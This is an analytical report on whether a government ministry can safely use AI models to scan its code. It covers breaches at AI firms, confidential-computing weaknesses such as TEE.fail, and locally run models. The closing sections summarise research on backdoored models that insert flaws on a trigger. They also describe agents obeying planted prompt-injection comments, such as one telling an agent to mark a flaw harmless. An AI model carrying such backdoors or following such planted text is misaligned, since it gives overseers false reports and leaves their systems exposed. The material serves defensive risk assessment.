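The intruder opened 185 private entries, 53 of them about severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those in the released version of Firefox. The other ten stayed open for between a few days and 335 days after the intruder read about them. The three slowest repairs took 131, 157 and 335 days, a total of 623. The other seven took at most 194 days combined, so three flaws accounted for at least three-quarters of the total exposure time.

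Yet Mozilla knew of only one that had been used in an attack, and it was open for less than 36 days. The attackers used it to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Flaw-days measure how long an attacker has to use a flaw, but they don't predict which flaw the attacker will choose.

### Break-ins at AI companies

Intruders broke into several AI companies' systems in 2026 and reached models, source code and login credentials. They are not known to have reached stores of customers' prompts.

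In April, a few people in a private Discord chat got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a company that helps train AI, to guess where the model was hosted. They used Mythos for about two weeks, reportedly not for attacks. Anthropic then revoked their access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre.

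Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web. On that account, the group could use the model but could not read what other customers had sent it. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, argued that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. His claim is a guess, and it concerns use of the model rather than customers' data. The incident is more useful as a warning about contractors, because the six outside firms that check Anthropic's open-source findings hold the kind of information a spy would want.

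Mistral was the next victim. A criminal group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in TanStack, a free set of tools for building websites, and the code infected a Mistral developer's device. The attackers then published poisoned versions of the software kits that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. Mistral published a security notice on 12 May, the same day its chief executive, Mensch, told deputies that Mythos must not scan the army's code.

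According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the compromised SDK packages were available for about three hours each. One did not work. The other searched Linux machines for login credentials when a program loaded it, so a customer who installed it could lose passwords even if nobody touched the data Mistral held.

TeamPCP then offered to sell what it said were about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories for $25,000. Mistral confirmed that the group had got into a code management system, but said that its hosted services and the user data it managed were safe, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists some of the names the group published, including "chatbot-security-evaluation" and "pfizer-rfp-2025". The second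 looks like a bid for work from the drug company Pfizer. If so, the thieves may have documents about what a customer wanted to build, even if Mistral is right that no user data was taken.

The same campaign also hit Mistral's American rivals, so the attack on Mistral does not show that it is less secure than they are. The campaign compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers took a limited number of credentials from some of the company's internal code repositories, according to Notebookcheck. They also got into internal repositories at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service that stores code for a large share of the world's software developers. According to The Hacker News (2026), GitHub said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories, but some of its internal ones contained excerpts from customer-support conversations. A ministry that worries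 about sending code to an AI provider should ask the same questions about wherever it already keeps that code.

In June, OpenAI had another break-in, this time by people who reported it. Three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron uploaded a malicious image to OpenAI's user forum, exploiting a flaw in an image-processing tool. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software still used the old version. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the researchers' first attempt, developed with Claude Opus 4.8 on 23 June, failed against the forum's defences. Anthropic released Opus 5 the next day, and it quickly found a way round them.

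The forum shared a login system with OpenAI's internal tools. A configuration mistake let the researchers take over an employee's account and reach the company's private code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report, but a foreign intelligence service with the same access would not have reported it. The code could show an intruder where customers' prompts are stored and how the company protects them, though access to the code does not necessarily give access to the prompts.

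### When criminals do the stealing

TeamPCP seems to have been a criminal group rather than a state one. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged part in the group. Police say TeamPCP compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (Mon Guide Finance, 2026). The European Commission was among the victims.

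A Google researcher estimated that the group had earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars by extortion. It gave other criminal groups access to the stolen data in return for a share of any ransoms, but at least one of them kept the money instead of sharing it. An intelligence service could also have bought stolen data. The group offered Mistral's code for $25,000, which any government could afford, and promised to sell it to a single buyer. Outsiders would then have known about the theft but not who had bought the code.

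Buyers may also get another chance to buy leaked data months later. On 17 September someone again advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied a new intrusion, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code looked much like what had leaked in May.

### Why silence is weak evidence

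None of these incidents is a documented case of a state getting a foreign customer's security data through an AI provider, by order or by theft. A state did steal data from F5, but F5 makes network equipment. The known intruders in the AI cases were criminals, researchers and curious users.

The lack of a public example offers little reassurance, because American and Chinese secrecy rules mostly keep such cases from becoming public when a state uses a legal order.

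Companies can also miss an ordinary theft for months. The security company CrowdSec (2026) learned on 16 September that someone had leaked its private code in May. It said the leak included no client data. If the leak had contained the invented ministry's 40 flaws, the ministry could have taken its full 90 days to repair them before learning of the leak.

If five leaks to states had happened, and each had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public within a few years, there would still be a 59% chance that none had become public. A lack of public reports is better evidence against theft by criminals, who have to advertise what they want to sell. If TeamPCP had taken a large provider's customer prompts, it would probably have said so.

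### How far the older cases apply to AI providers

F5 and Mozilla kept records of flaws for as long as they needed them to make repairs. AI providers often delete prompts after 30 days or keep none. This protects customers well against a thief who gets in once and leaves, but much less against one who stays, as the intruders at F5 and Mozilla did. The invented ministry sends 5,000 prompts a day, so an intruder who kept copying its 30-day log for a year would get nearly two million, about twelve times as many as in a single theft.

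Zero data retention removes that log, but prompts still pass through the provider's machines. Hosted lists of findings are probably a thief's best target. They are more like Mozilla's database, because the provider keeps them while customers fix the vulnerabilities.

A flaw in F5's BIG-IP works against everyone who has not patched it. An AI provider has far more kinds of customers than F5, but a flaw in one customer's own software, such as a ministry's program, usually works only against that customer. The exceptions are flaws in software from customers that supply many others, such as Infosys. Someone who stole flaws from an AI provider would get many separate ways into many organisations and would have to decide which were worth using, though a good model could do much of that sorting.

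Recovery would also be harder. F5 and Mozilla made the software that contained the stolen flaws, so they could write patches and release them to everyone at once. An AI provider could only warn its customers, who would each have to repair their own code. If the provider had already deleted the prompts, it might not be able to tell a customer which flaws the thief had read about. A ministry that uses a hosted scanner should therefore keep its own record of what it sent and what came back, so that it can start fixing the worst open flaws as soon as it is warned.

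## Confidential computing: keeping data unreadable to the provider

Even with short retention and European hosting, the provider can still read each prompt while the model answers it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside protected hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, which is supposed to keep out even the people who operate the server. If it works, a provider secretly ordered to hand over a ministry's code has nothing readable to give.

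### One prompt through a protected machine

An AI server has ordinary processors, often from Intel or AMD, and graphics processors, usually from Nvidia, which do most of the model's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how the Intel and Nvidia protections fit together. If the invented ministry sent a file of login code to such a server, it would go through roughly these steps:

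1. When the protected machine starts, the Intel processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. The Nvidia chip signs a similar report on its own state. Together, these signed reports are the attestation.
2. Whoever holds the key to the model checks the attestation before releasing the key. In the design that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes, the model stays encrypted until it is inside the protected memory.
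3. The ministry's software checks the attestation too. It compares the fingerprint with a version the ministry has approved, and sends nothing if they differ.
4. The ministry's software encrypts the prompt so that only this protected machine can open it. A reseller in between can pass it on but can't read it.
5. The machine decrypts the prompt and the model reads it. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operating system never gets, and the chips encrypt what they send each other.
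6. The machine encrypts the answer and sends it back to the ministry.

The text is still readable in step 5, because the model could not work otherwise. The hardware prevents the server's administrators from reading it, but the software running inside can read all of it.

### Whom the ministry still has to trust

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so the ministry has to trust the software's author. A program that copied every prompt to the provider's head office could have a genuine attestation. The fingerprint is useful only if somebody has read the source code and confirmed that it produces that fingerprint. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs of which code ran on which day, so that auditors can check afterwards.

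If the provider decides which software fingerprints qualify for the keys, it can approve a new version whenever it likes. The ministry is safer if its own software refuses unfamiliar versions, but it must then review each update or stop using the service.

The chip makers also have to build the hardware correctly and guard their signing keys. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about AI models, assumes that Intel's processor and Nvidia's H100 chip work as described, and it excludes physical attacks. Attestation also doesn't show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out about Nvidia's version, so a server in Virginia and one in Frankfurt could produce equally valid attestations.

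### How much slower it is

Speed is a weaker reason to avoid protected hardware than it used to be. Asad and Grunseid ran the same server with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four Nvidia B200 chips and about 3% slower on eight. The slowdown could reach 30–40% with unmodified software, or with long prompts and short answers. Training a model on eight chips was 10–13% slower.

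The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The delay comes mainly from encrypting what passes between the chips. Each instruction sent to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer. One test program sent about 181 instructions for each step. Sending them separately took 2.4 times as long with protection on, but bundling them cut the slowdown to 4%.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. Older chips show similar bottlenecks. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites tests on the H100 in which encrypted transfers between the processors were the main cause of delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes extra copying between protected and unprotected memory on the H200.

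For the ministry, a 3% penalty would add about 45 minutes to a scan that takes a day, and a 30% penalty would add at least seven hours. Some of the best results depended on a modified version of SGLang, a free program for running models, so a ministry that wanted that speed would also have to review the changes.

### What a customer can buy

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process itself. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, calls it the state of the art. Apple publishes the software its servers run so researchers can inspect it. But Apple built the system for its own AI features, so a ministry can't use it to scan code with Claude.

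Google has a comparable system, Private AI Compute, and Meta uses protected hardware to process WhatsApp messages with AI, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. *OpenPcc* says Google's privacy claims are hard to verify because outsiders can inspect neither the source code nor the finished program.

Google Cloud rents protected machines with H100 chips (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026), and Microsoft rents similar ones on Azure. The customer has to supply the model, which in practice means an open-weight one. A protected machine on Azure does not come with the OpenAI models from Microsoft's Foundry service.

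OpenAI comes closest to offering what a foreign ministry would want. On 25 November 2026 it began testing Private Inference, which runs its frontier models in protected hardware, with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is still adding capacity and has given no date for general release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that it had not announced a price. OpenAI says outsiders can verify the protection, but the small pilot offers little evidence of that so far.

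Anthropic has published a white paper outlining a system that would protect both the customer's data and the company's model, but as far as is publicly known, it does not sell a service based on that design. *OpenPcc* describes the white paper as a high-level overview with no working implementation. Anthropic does offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but this covers stored logs and does not by itself stop the company's machines from reading a prompt as they answer it.

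In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such a proof would catch a reseller who secretly substituted a cheaper model, but it would not hide the prompt from anyone.

In September, the Canadian company Cohere added protected hardware to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere planned to publish the software that runs the models so auditors could check that it keeps no data. Smaller companies such as Phala and NEAR AI also sell access to models running on protected hardware.

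| Service | Can a ministry buy it? | Models | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Only as part of Apple's products | Those behind Apple's AI features | Attestation and published software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Not as a general code scanner | Google's own | Little, according to *OpenPcc* |
| Google Cloud and Azure protected machines | Yes | Whatever the customer can load | Chip makers' attestations and the customer's own software |
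| OpenAI Private Inference | Only in a small pilot | OpenAI's frontier models | Attestation, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's design | No known product | None | A white paper |
| Cohere Model Vault | Yes | Cohere's | Serving software, once published |
| Phala and NEAR AI | Yes | Mainly open-weight | Attestation and much of the source code |

A ministry that wants protected hardware now can therefore get it most easily by using an open-weight model. To run the strongest American models on protected hardware, it would have to join OpenAI's pilot.

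### Genuine hardware, flawed software

Several failures became public in November 2026. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers and detected someone trying to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala.

According to Miller, Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attackers had also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. The hardware should have stopped them if it had been used properly. This is a rare public case of prompts leaking from AI providers, although the secrets in them were bait.

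Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's confidential computing environment while its protection was on. The company had left an administrative function in SGLang without a password, and a bug in the company's own software let the attacker reach it. The hardware worked but did not stop the attack, because the flaw was in the approved software.

Teemoon, an outside company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had come close to preventing this. It noticed the missing password in August but missed the rest of the attack. Another flaw, in the privacy service Venice, could have let an insider substitute an encryption key and read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed it. Miller knows of only one professional review of the software underlying these services, a 2025 audit of a shared component.

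These are small companies, and OpenAI can afford much better engineers and auditors. But public code helped outsiders find the problems, and a large provider that keeps its code secret would lose that help.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the confidential computing protection on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that the equipment used to observe the memory cost less than $1,000. An earlier estimate was about $170,000.

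Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says it takes about 15.

Chuang and colleagues obtained a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them forge attestations for machines that had no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI software unprotected while passing the checks. On AMD machines, they extracted keys from software running inside the protected environment.

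The chipmakers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's technology is not meant to protect against such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot correct the memory encryption on current processors. Intel's list of affected processors includes the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used for their speed tests.

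When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. The makers' position is also reasonable for a bank that mainly fears internet hackers, who can't touch the server. It is much less reassuring for a ministry that fears the provider or the government behind it, because they may control the building. The researchers' poster states, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

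Some attacks need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2023 attack called CacheWarp that used software alone to defeat part of AMD's protection. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked updates, which could have let an attacker load a malicious update. Makers can usually patch software flaws like these, so a customer should reject attestations from machines without the latest updates, although this check would not have caught TEE.fail.

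### Could a state get round the protection?

Suppose an American agency orders the provider to make its software copy the invented ministry's prompts. This change would alter the software's fingerprint, so if the ministry accepts only versions it has reviewed, the ministry's own software would refuse to connect. The ministry would see that the provider's software had changed, but would probably assume this was a routine update.

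Routine updates make this hard. Teemoon reviewed dozens of NEAR AI software packages between July and November, at least one a week on average. A ministry that could not keep up might decide to trust anything the provider had signed, and would then accept the copying version too. Publishing the code would force the agency to hide its change from outside readers. The agency might succeed, since the flaw at Venice got past four reviews.

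It is unclear how far American law lets an agency order such a change. Surveillance orders can require technical assistance, but rewriting a product goes further than handing over stored data. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no appeals court decided the question.

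A false certificate from the chip maker would be much harder to spot. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation with meaningless fingerprints, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A real attacker would copy the approved fingerprint, so the ministry's check would find a match. Intel could issue a false certificate without breaking into anything, because it controls the keys that everyone else relies on.

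The agency would also need the provider to send the ministry's prompts to the false machine. This is possible in principle, because the US government has jurisdiction over Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the leading American AI companies. There is no public evidence that a chip maker has ever done it, and a chip maker caught in even one forgery could lose a great deal of foreign business.

Physical access may be easier to arrange than either. An agency that could get into the data centre with the provider's help might not need the chip maker. Location therefore matters more than the attestation alone suggests. Chuang and colleagues describe two defences: checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, and accepting only named processors in places the customer trusts. Some blockchain projects are already adopting them.

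A French ministry could combine these defences with European hosting. The American provider would supply the software, a French company would guard the machines, and the ministry would accept only processors on its own list. An American agency could order the provider to change the software, but it would not have easy physical access to the server. This arrangement would avoid the worst weakness in each approach, but the provider would have to agree to run its model in a foreign data centre, and an export order like the one in June 2026 could still block the arrangement.

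Ansari, who is more pessimistic, assessed twenty ways to monitor or control how companies run AI models and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. The study is about regulators checking on AI operators rather than customers protecting secrets, but the difficulty is similar because in both cases the suspected party controls the machine.

Even imperfect protection makes an agency's work harder. With zero data retention alone, an agency that arrived on day 20 could still collect about 70 to 470 flaw-days from the ministry's new prompts. If the ministry's software refused the altered version, the agency would collect none. This protection does not cover a list of findings that the provider stores in readable form while the ministry makes repairs.

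### What encryption leaves visible

Protected hardware hides the contents of a prompt but not the fact that somebody sent it. Kakkad and colleagues treat prompt lengths, timing, identifiers and accounting records as a separate privacy problem. The provider needs some of this information to bill the customer.

The records would show one very busy day for the invented ministry, followed by weeks of shorter exchanges. An analyst could reasonably guess that the ministry had scanned a large program and was repairing it, and could see roughly when the work stopped. A burst of log analysis at three in the morning might reveal a break-in before the ministry announced it.

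Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI still learns the category of each misuse alert, which reveals a little more. A cyberattack alert triggered by a defence ministry's account would suggest that the ministry's engineers were working on something exploitable.

OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a service that passes encrypted prompts through a relay, which separates the customer's network address from the content. This works only if the relay's operator and the AI provider do not compare records. It would do little for a ministry with its own dedicated installation, since every prompt that arrives there must be the ministry's. Sending prompts at a steady rate, with some dummy ones mixed in, would better hide the timing and volume of the ministry's real prompts but would cost more.

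### Why not compute on encrypted data?

In theory, the provider never needs to see readable text. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the customer can open. Secure multiparty computation splits the data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. Neither method depends on a chip maker's attestation, so a stolen Intel key would not compromise them.

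The obstacle is speed, because simple operations take far more computation on encrypted data, and a large model performs billions of them for each token. In 2023, a multiparty system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token description of one flaw would take almost 42 hours.

Methods have improved since then, but the models a ministry would want for finding flaws are also much larger. Even a system a hundred times faster than PUMA on such a model would take 25 minutes per description. At 5,000 prompts a day, the ministry would need about 87 of these systems running around the clock.

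## Running models on hardware the customer controls

If a ministry runs a model on its own machines, or "on-premises", no provider receives its prompts, so it does not need to hide them. France chose this arrangement for its armed forces four months before Mensch told deputies that Mythos must not scan the army's code.

### France's agreement with Mistral

On 8 January 2026, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral. Marchandon's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement lets the armed forces and several public bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. Those bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the agreement lasts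 three years and that its value is undisclosed.

A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show what the army has installed. Army Recognition suggests uses such as translating manuals and searching maintenance records, but says it inferred these from Mistral's product range. That range includes coding models, which the army could presumably order under the agreement to scan its own code.

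Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure". The ministry's classified AI supercomputer, ASGARD, is an obvious candidate, though neither the ministry nor Mistral has publicly said that the company's models run there.

If the ministry owns and operates the machines, Mistral does not see the prompts unless somebody sends them. But Mistral also plans to fine-tune models (train finished models further) on defence data. If its own engineers do this, they will see some of the data, even if it never leaves a ministry building. Models can also memorise passages from their training data, so a model fine-tuned on the army's code might repeat parts of it, and the ministry would have to keep that model as secret as the code. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the agreement, but it is unclear from the public announcements whether Mistral may keep a copy of the model.

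In an interview reported in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), Mensch said that customers' choices about deployment and use are not Mistral's business. But he also said the company always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them". He was dismissing fears of AI running amok, so "we" may only have meant people in general. A defence customer should still check that Mistral cannot switch off the models it supplies.

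Mistral also has contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, for which it is a foreign provider. If they run its models on their own machines, they are protected from a French government demand just as France is protected from an American one.

### Mistral's security model

In May, Mistral was discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks that was meant to be a standard product. The Star reported that the company had already been helping banking customers find flaws. BNP Paribas, which extended its partnership with Mistral for three years, was reportedly testing the model. Its IT chief, Marc Camus, said the big change was the speed and scale at which banks now had to deal with flaws, according to heise online's *European answer to Mythos*. The bank has not published test results.

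There is more evidence about Mistral Large 4, a general model that the company also promotes for cyber defence. Mistral previewed it on 6 October and released it for download on 29 October, after testing with governments and companies. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real memory errors in open-source programs. It tied with the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76%.

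The scores come from Mistral's own chart, but LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that tests by the independent company Artificial Analysis support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity while showing weaknesses in programming. The chart compares only open models, so it does not test Mensch's claim that Mistral can find everything credited to Mythos. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored only 29%, while its Flash version scored 74%, so something other than skill, perhaps refusals to do some tasks, may be affecting the scores.

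CyberGym covers programs written in C and C++, where memory errors are common. A ministry's login page is more likely to have mistakes in its rules about who may see what, and a good CyberGym score is weak evidence that a model can find them. The ministry would learn more by running the model on old versions of its own code, whose flaws it already knows.

Mistral has also given the security company Orange Cyberdefense early access to a specialized version of Large 4 for penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and incident response, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026). A ministry that downloads the public version may therefore not get Mistral's best security model.

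### What can still get out

A ministry has broadly three ways to run a capable model locally. It can download an open-weight model, have a domestic company install one, or buy a foreign company's closed model on a system with no outside connection.

A customer can run a downloaded model without sending any data outside its own network, but the software around the model may still connect to the internet. For instance, vLLM, a popular free program for running models, sends its developers usage statistics unless the user turns this off. The statistics describe the hardware and settings, not the prompts. An agent with web access is a bigger risk, because it might search the web for an error message that names an internal server. Blocking all outgoing connections prevents both the reporting and the searches.

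A domestic supplier may want to check licences, send updates and help with faults. A licence check can work offline, with a key that expires on a set date. Support files are more dangerous, because a crash report can contain the prompt that caused the crash. In 2023 the American login company Okta disclosed that intruders had taken support files from 134 of its customers. Some of the files contained tokens that let the intruders take over customers' sessions. A ministry should have its staff read each support file before sending it.

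Google's Gemini is the best-known example of a foreign closed model on a disconnected system. Since August 2025, Google has offered it on a version of its cloud that customers can install in their own buildings and run without an internet connection. Singapore's government technology agency was among the first customers Google named. The German armed forces' IT company and NATO's communications agency also ordered the disconnected cloud in 2025, though that does not show they use Gemini on it.

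An American agency could still order Google to alter an update for such a system. The altered software could collect the ministry's prompts, but the system has no outside connection, so someone would have to carry them out, perhaps on a disk or in a support file. The risk therefore depends partly on whether Google, a local partner or the customer operates the equipment.

Google also has to protect its model, because the customer has the machine that contains it. Google uses Nvidia's confidential computing to prevent the customer from reading the model. TEE.fail requires physical access, which the customer has, so the attack is a concern for the provider too. That may be one reason why no foreign government is publicly known to run Mythos on a disconnected system, although India wanted the model hosted on its own soil.

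| Option | What could still get out | Who can withhold new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight model | Usage statistics, agents' web searches | The model's maker |
| Domestic company's model on the customer's machines | Support files, copies of fine-tuned models | The domestic company |
| Foreign closed model, disconnected | Whatever staff carry out | The foreign company or its government |

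None of the three lets an outsider switch off a running copy at will, unless the licence expires or the supplier has built in an off switch. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is aiming Large 4 at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Customers still need permission to use it. Before the release, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned to use a custom licence, so a government should check the terms before building a service on the model.

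### How far behind the open models are

The best models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026).

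If that lag also applies to Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, open models should have caught up with its first version between early October and early November. A French army that refused Mythos in May would then have had to wait about half a year for an equally good model it could run itself. By that time Anthropic had released a better version.

Attackers who can get access to a closed model, for example with a stolen login, do not have to wait, and they have several to choose from. The BIS, a bank owned by central banks, cites British government tests in which Mythos solved 68.6% of expert-level hacking tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, did even better.

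How much a weaker local model hurts the defender depends on whether attackers can access the code. Suppose a foreign model would find all 40 of the invented ministry's flaws, but the local one finds only 32. The ministry finds the other eight about 200 days later, when a better open model arrives. With the foreign model, it would have fixed them after 45 days on average, so they stay open about 155 days longer on average.

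If attackers can find two of those eight flaws with a better model, choosing the local model adds about 310 flaw-days for the ministry. A leak from the foreign provider on day 10 would add about 1,460, so the local model is safer only if the chance of a leak is above roughly 21%. That threshold rises to 85% if attackers can find all eight flaws. If they can find none, because the code is secret and the system is hard to reach, the local model is safer however small the chance of a leak.

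So the capability gap is a strong reason not to use a local model on a public website, but a weak reason not to use one on missile software. This assumes that the local machines don't leak and that the eight missed flaws are no worse than the others.

A local model also has some advantages that narrow the gap. Franzen reports that, according to Mistral, closed providers may refuse legitimate security work because it resembles an attack. A ministry with its own model can scan every change to its code without worrying about filters or paying for each prompt. An attacker with a better model may still find something the scans missed, so other defences matter too. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* recommends two that don't require sending code to anyone: better detection of and response to attacks, and "zero trust", which means checking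 every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

### Hardware and staff

Large 4 has a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stanciuc reports that Mistral also offers a compressed version that runs on four Nvidia B200 chips. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up about 500 gigabytes. Four B200s have roughly 720 gigabytes of memory, which would leave about 220 gigabytes for the prompts being processed.

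A server with eight B200s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and could run two copies of the model. The invented ministry might budget like this:

- **Server:** $125,000 a year, if it lasts four years.
- **Electricity:** about $25,000 a year, at 14 kilowatts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- **Staff:** $450,000 a year for three engineers at $150,000 each.

The total is about $600,000 a year, three-quarters of it for staff. At 5,000 prompts a day, that is about 33 cents per prompt. A defence ministry can easily afford this, but it may struggle to find three engineers with security clearance, and three are too few to keep somebody on duty around the clock.

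A town hall can't afford its own hardware and would have to share. The French company Numspot plans to offer Mistral's models to public bodies and regulated companies as a managed service under SecNumCloud, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine : Numspot étend son partenariat avec Mistral AI* (2026). Customers would send their code to Numspot, so the models would not run on-premises, but both companies are French. An organisation could also save money by using a smaller model. Mistral's Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and runs on as few as four graphics processors, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*, so an organisation could use older and cheaper ones.

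### Badly secured local servers

An organisation that runs its own model also has to protect it. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI systems exposed on the internet, and that only 2% of them required a login at the web address. Mysterium sells security products, and some of the systems may have been public on purpose or protected in another way. Even so, the number is large enough to suggest that organisations often fail to secure the models they run.

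An exposed model lets strangers use the ministry's computing power. If they can also reach the model's logs or administrative functions, they may be able to read the ministry's prompts. In the break-in described earlier, NEAR AI had left an administrative function without a password. NEAR AI specializes in this field, so the ministry's three engineers could easily make the same mistake.

Local servers also need software from outside. The poisoned Mistral packages in May were available for about three hours, so a ministry that held every new package for a week before installing it would have avoided them. It would also have installed urgent security fixes a week late, unless it exempted them from the delay.

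A small organisation may well face more risk from running its own server badly than from a foreign government demanding its prompts from a competent provider. An army, by contrast, has specialists and can keep the server off the internet.

### Chinese models without a Chinese provider

Running a Chinese open-weight model locally removes most of the legal risk of using a Chinese AI service, because the company that made the model never receives the prompts.

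The remaining worry is that the model itself might behave badly in ways that are hard to notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which it ran from the downloaded files. The model wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when prompts had no political content. When a prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, not deliberate sabotage.

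The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a different weakness in September 2025. Agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. An attacker could hide a code comment that tells the agent to mark a flaw as harmless. An agent on a disconnected machine could not send the code to anyone, but it could still give the ministry a false report.

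Both organisations are American, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. No case of a deliberate back door in a leading Chinese open-weight model is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because a tester who does not know what triggers a back door might never activate it. The same is true of American and French models, although a ministry may have less reason to suspect their makers.

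By Raschka's figures, a ministry that refused Chinese models and used the best American open model instead would be about three months further behind.

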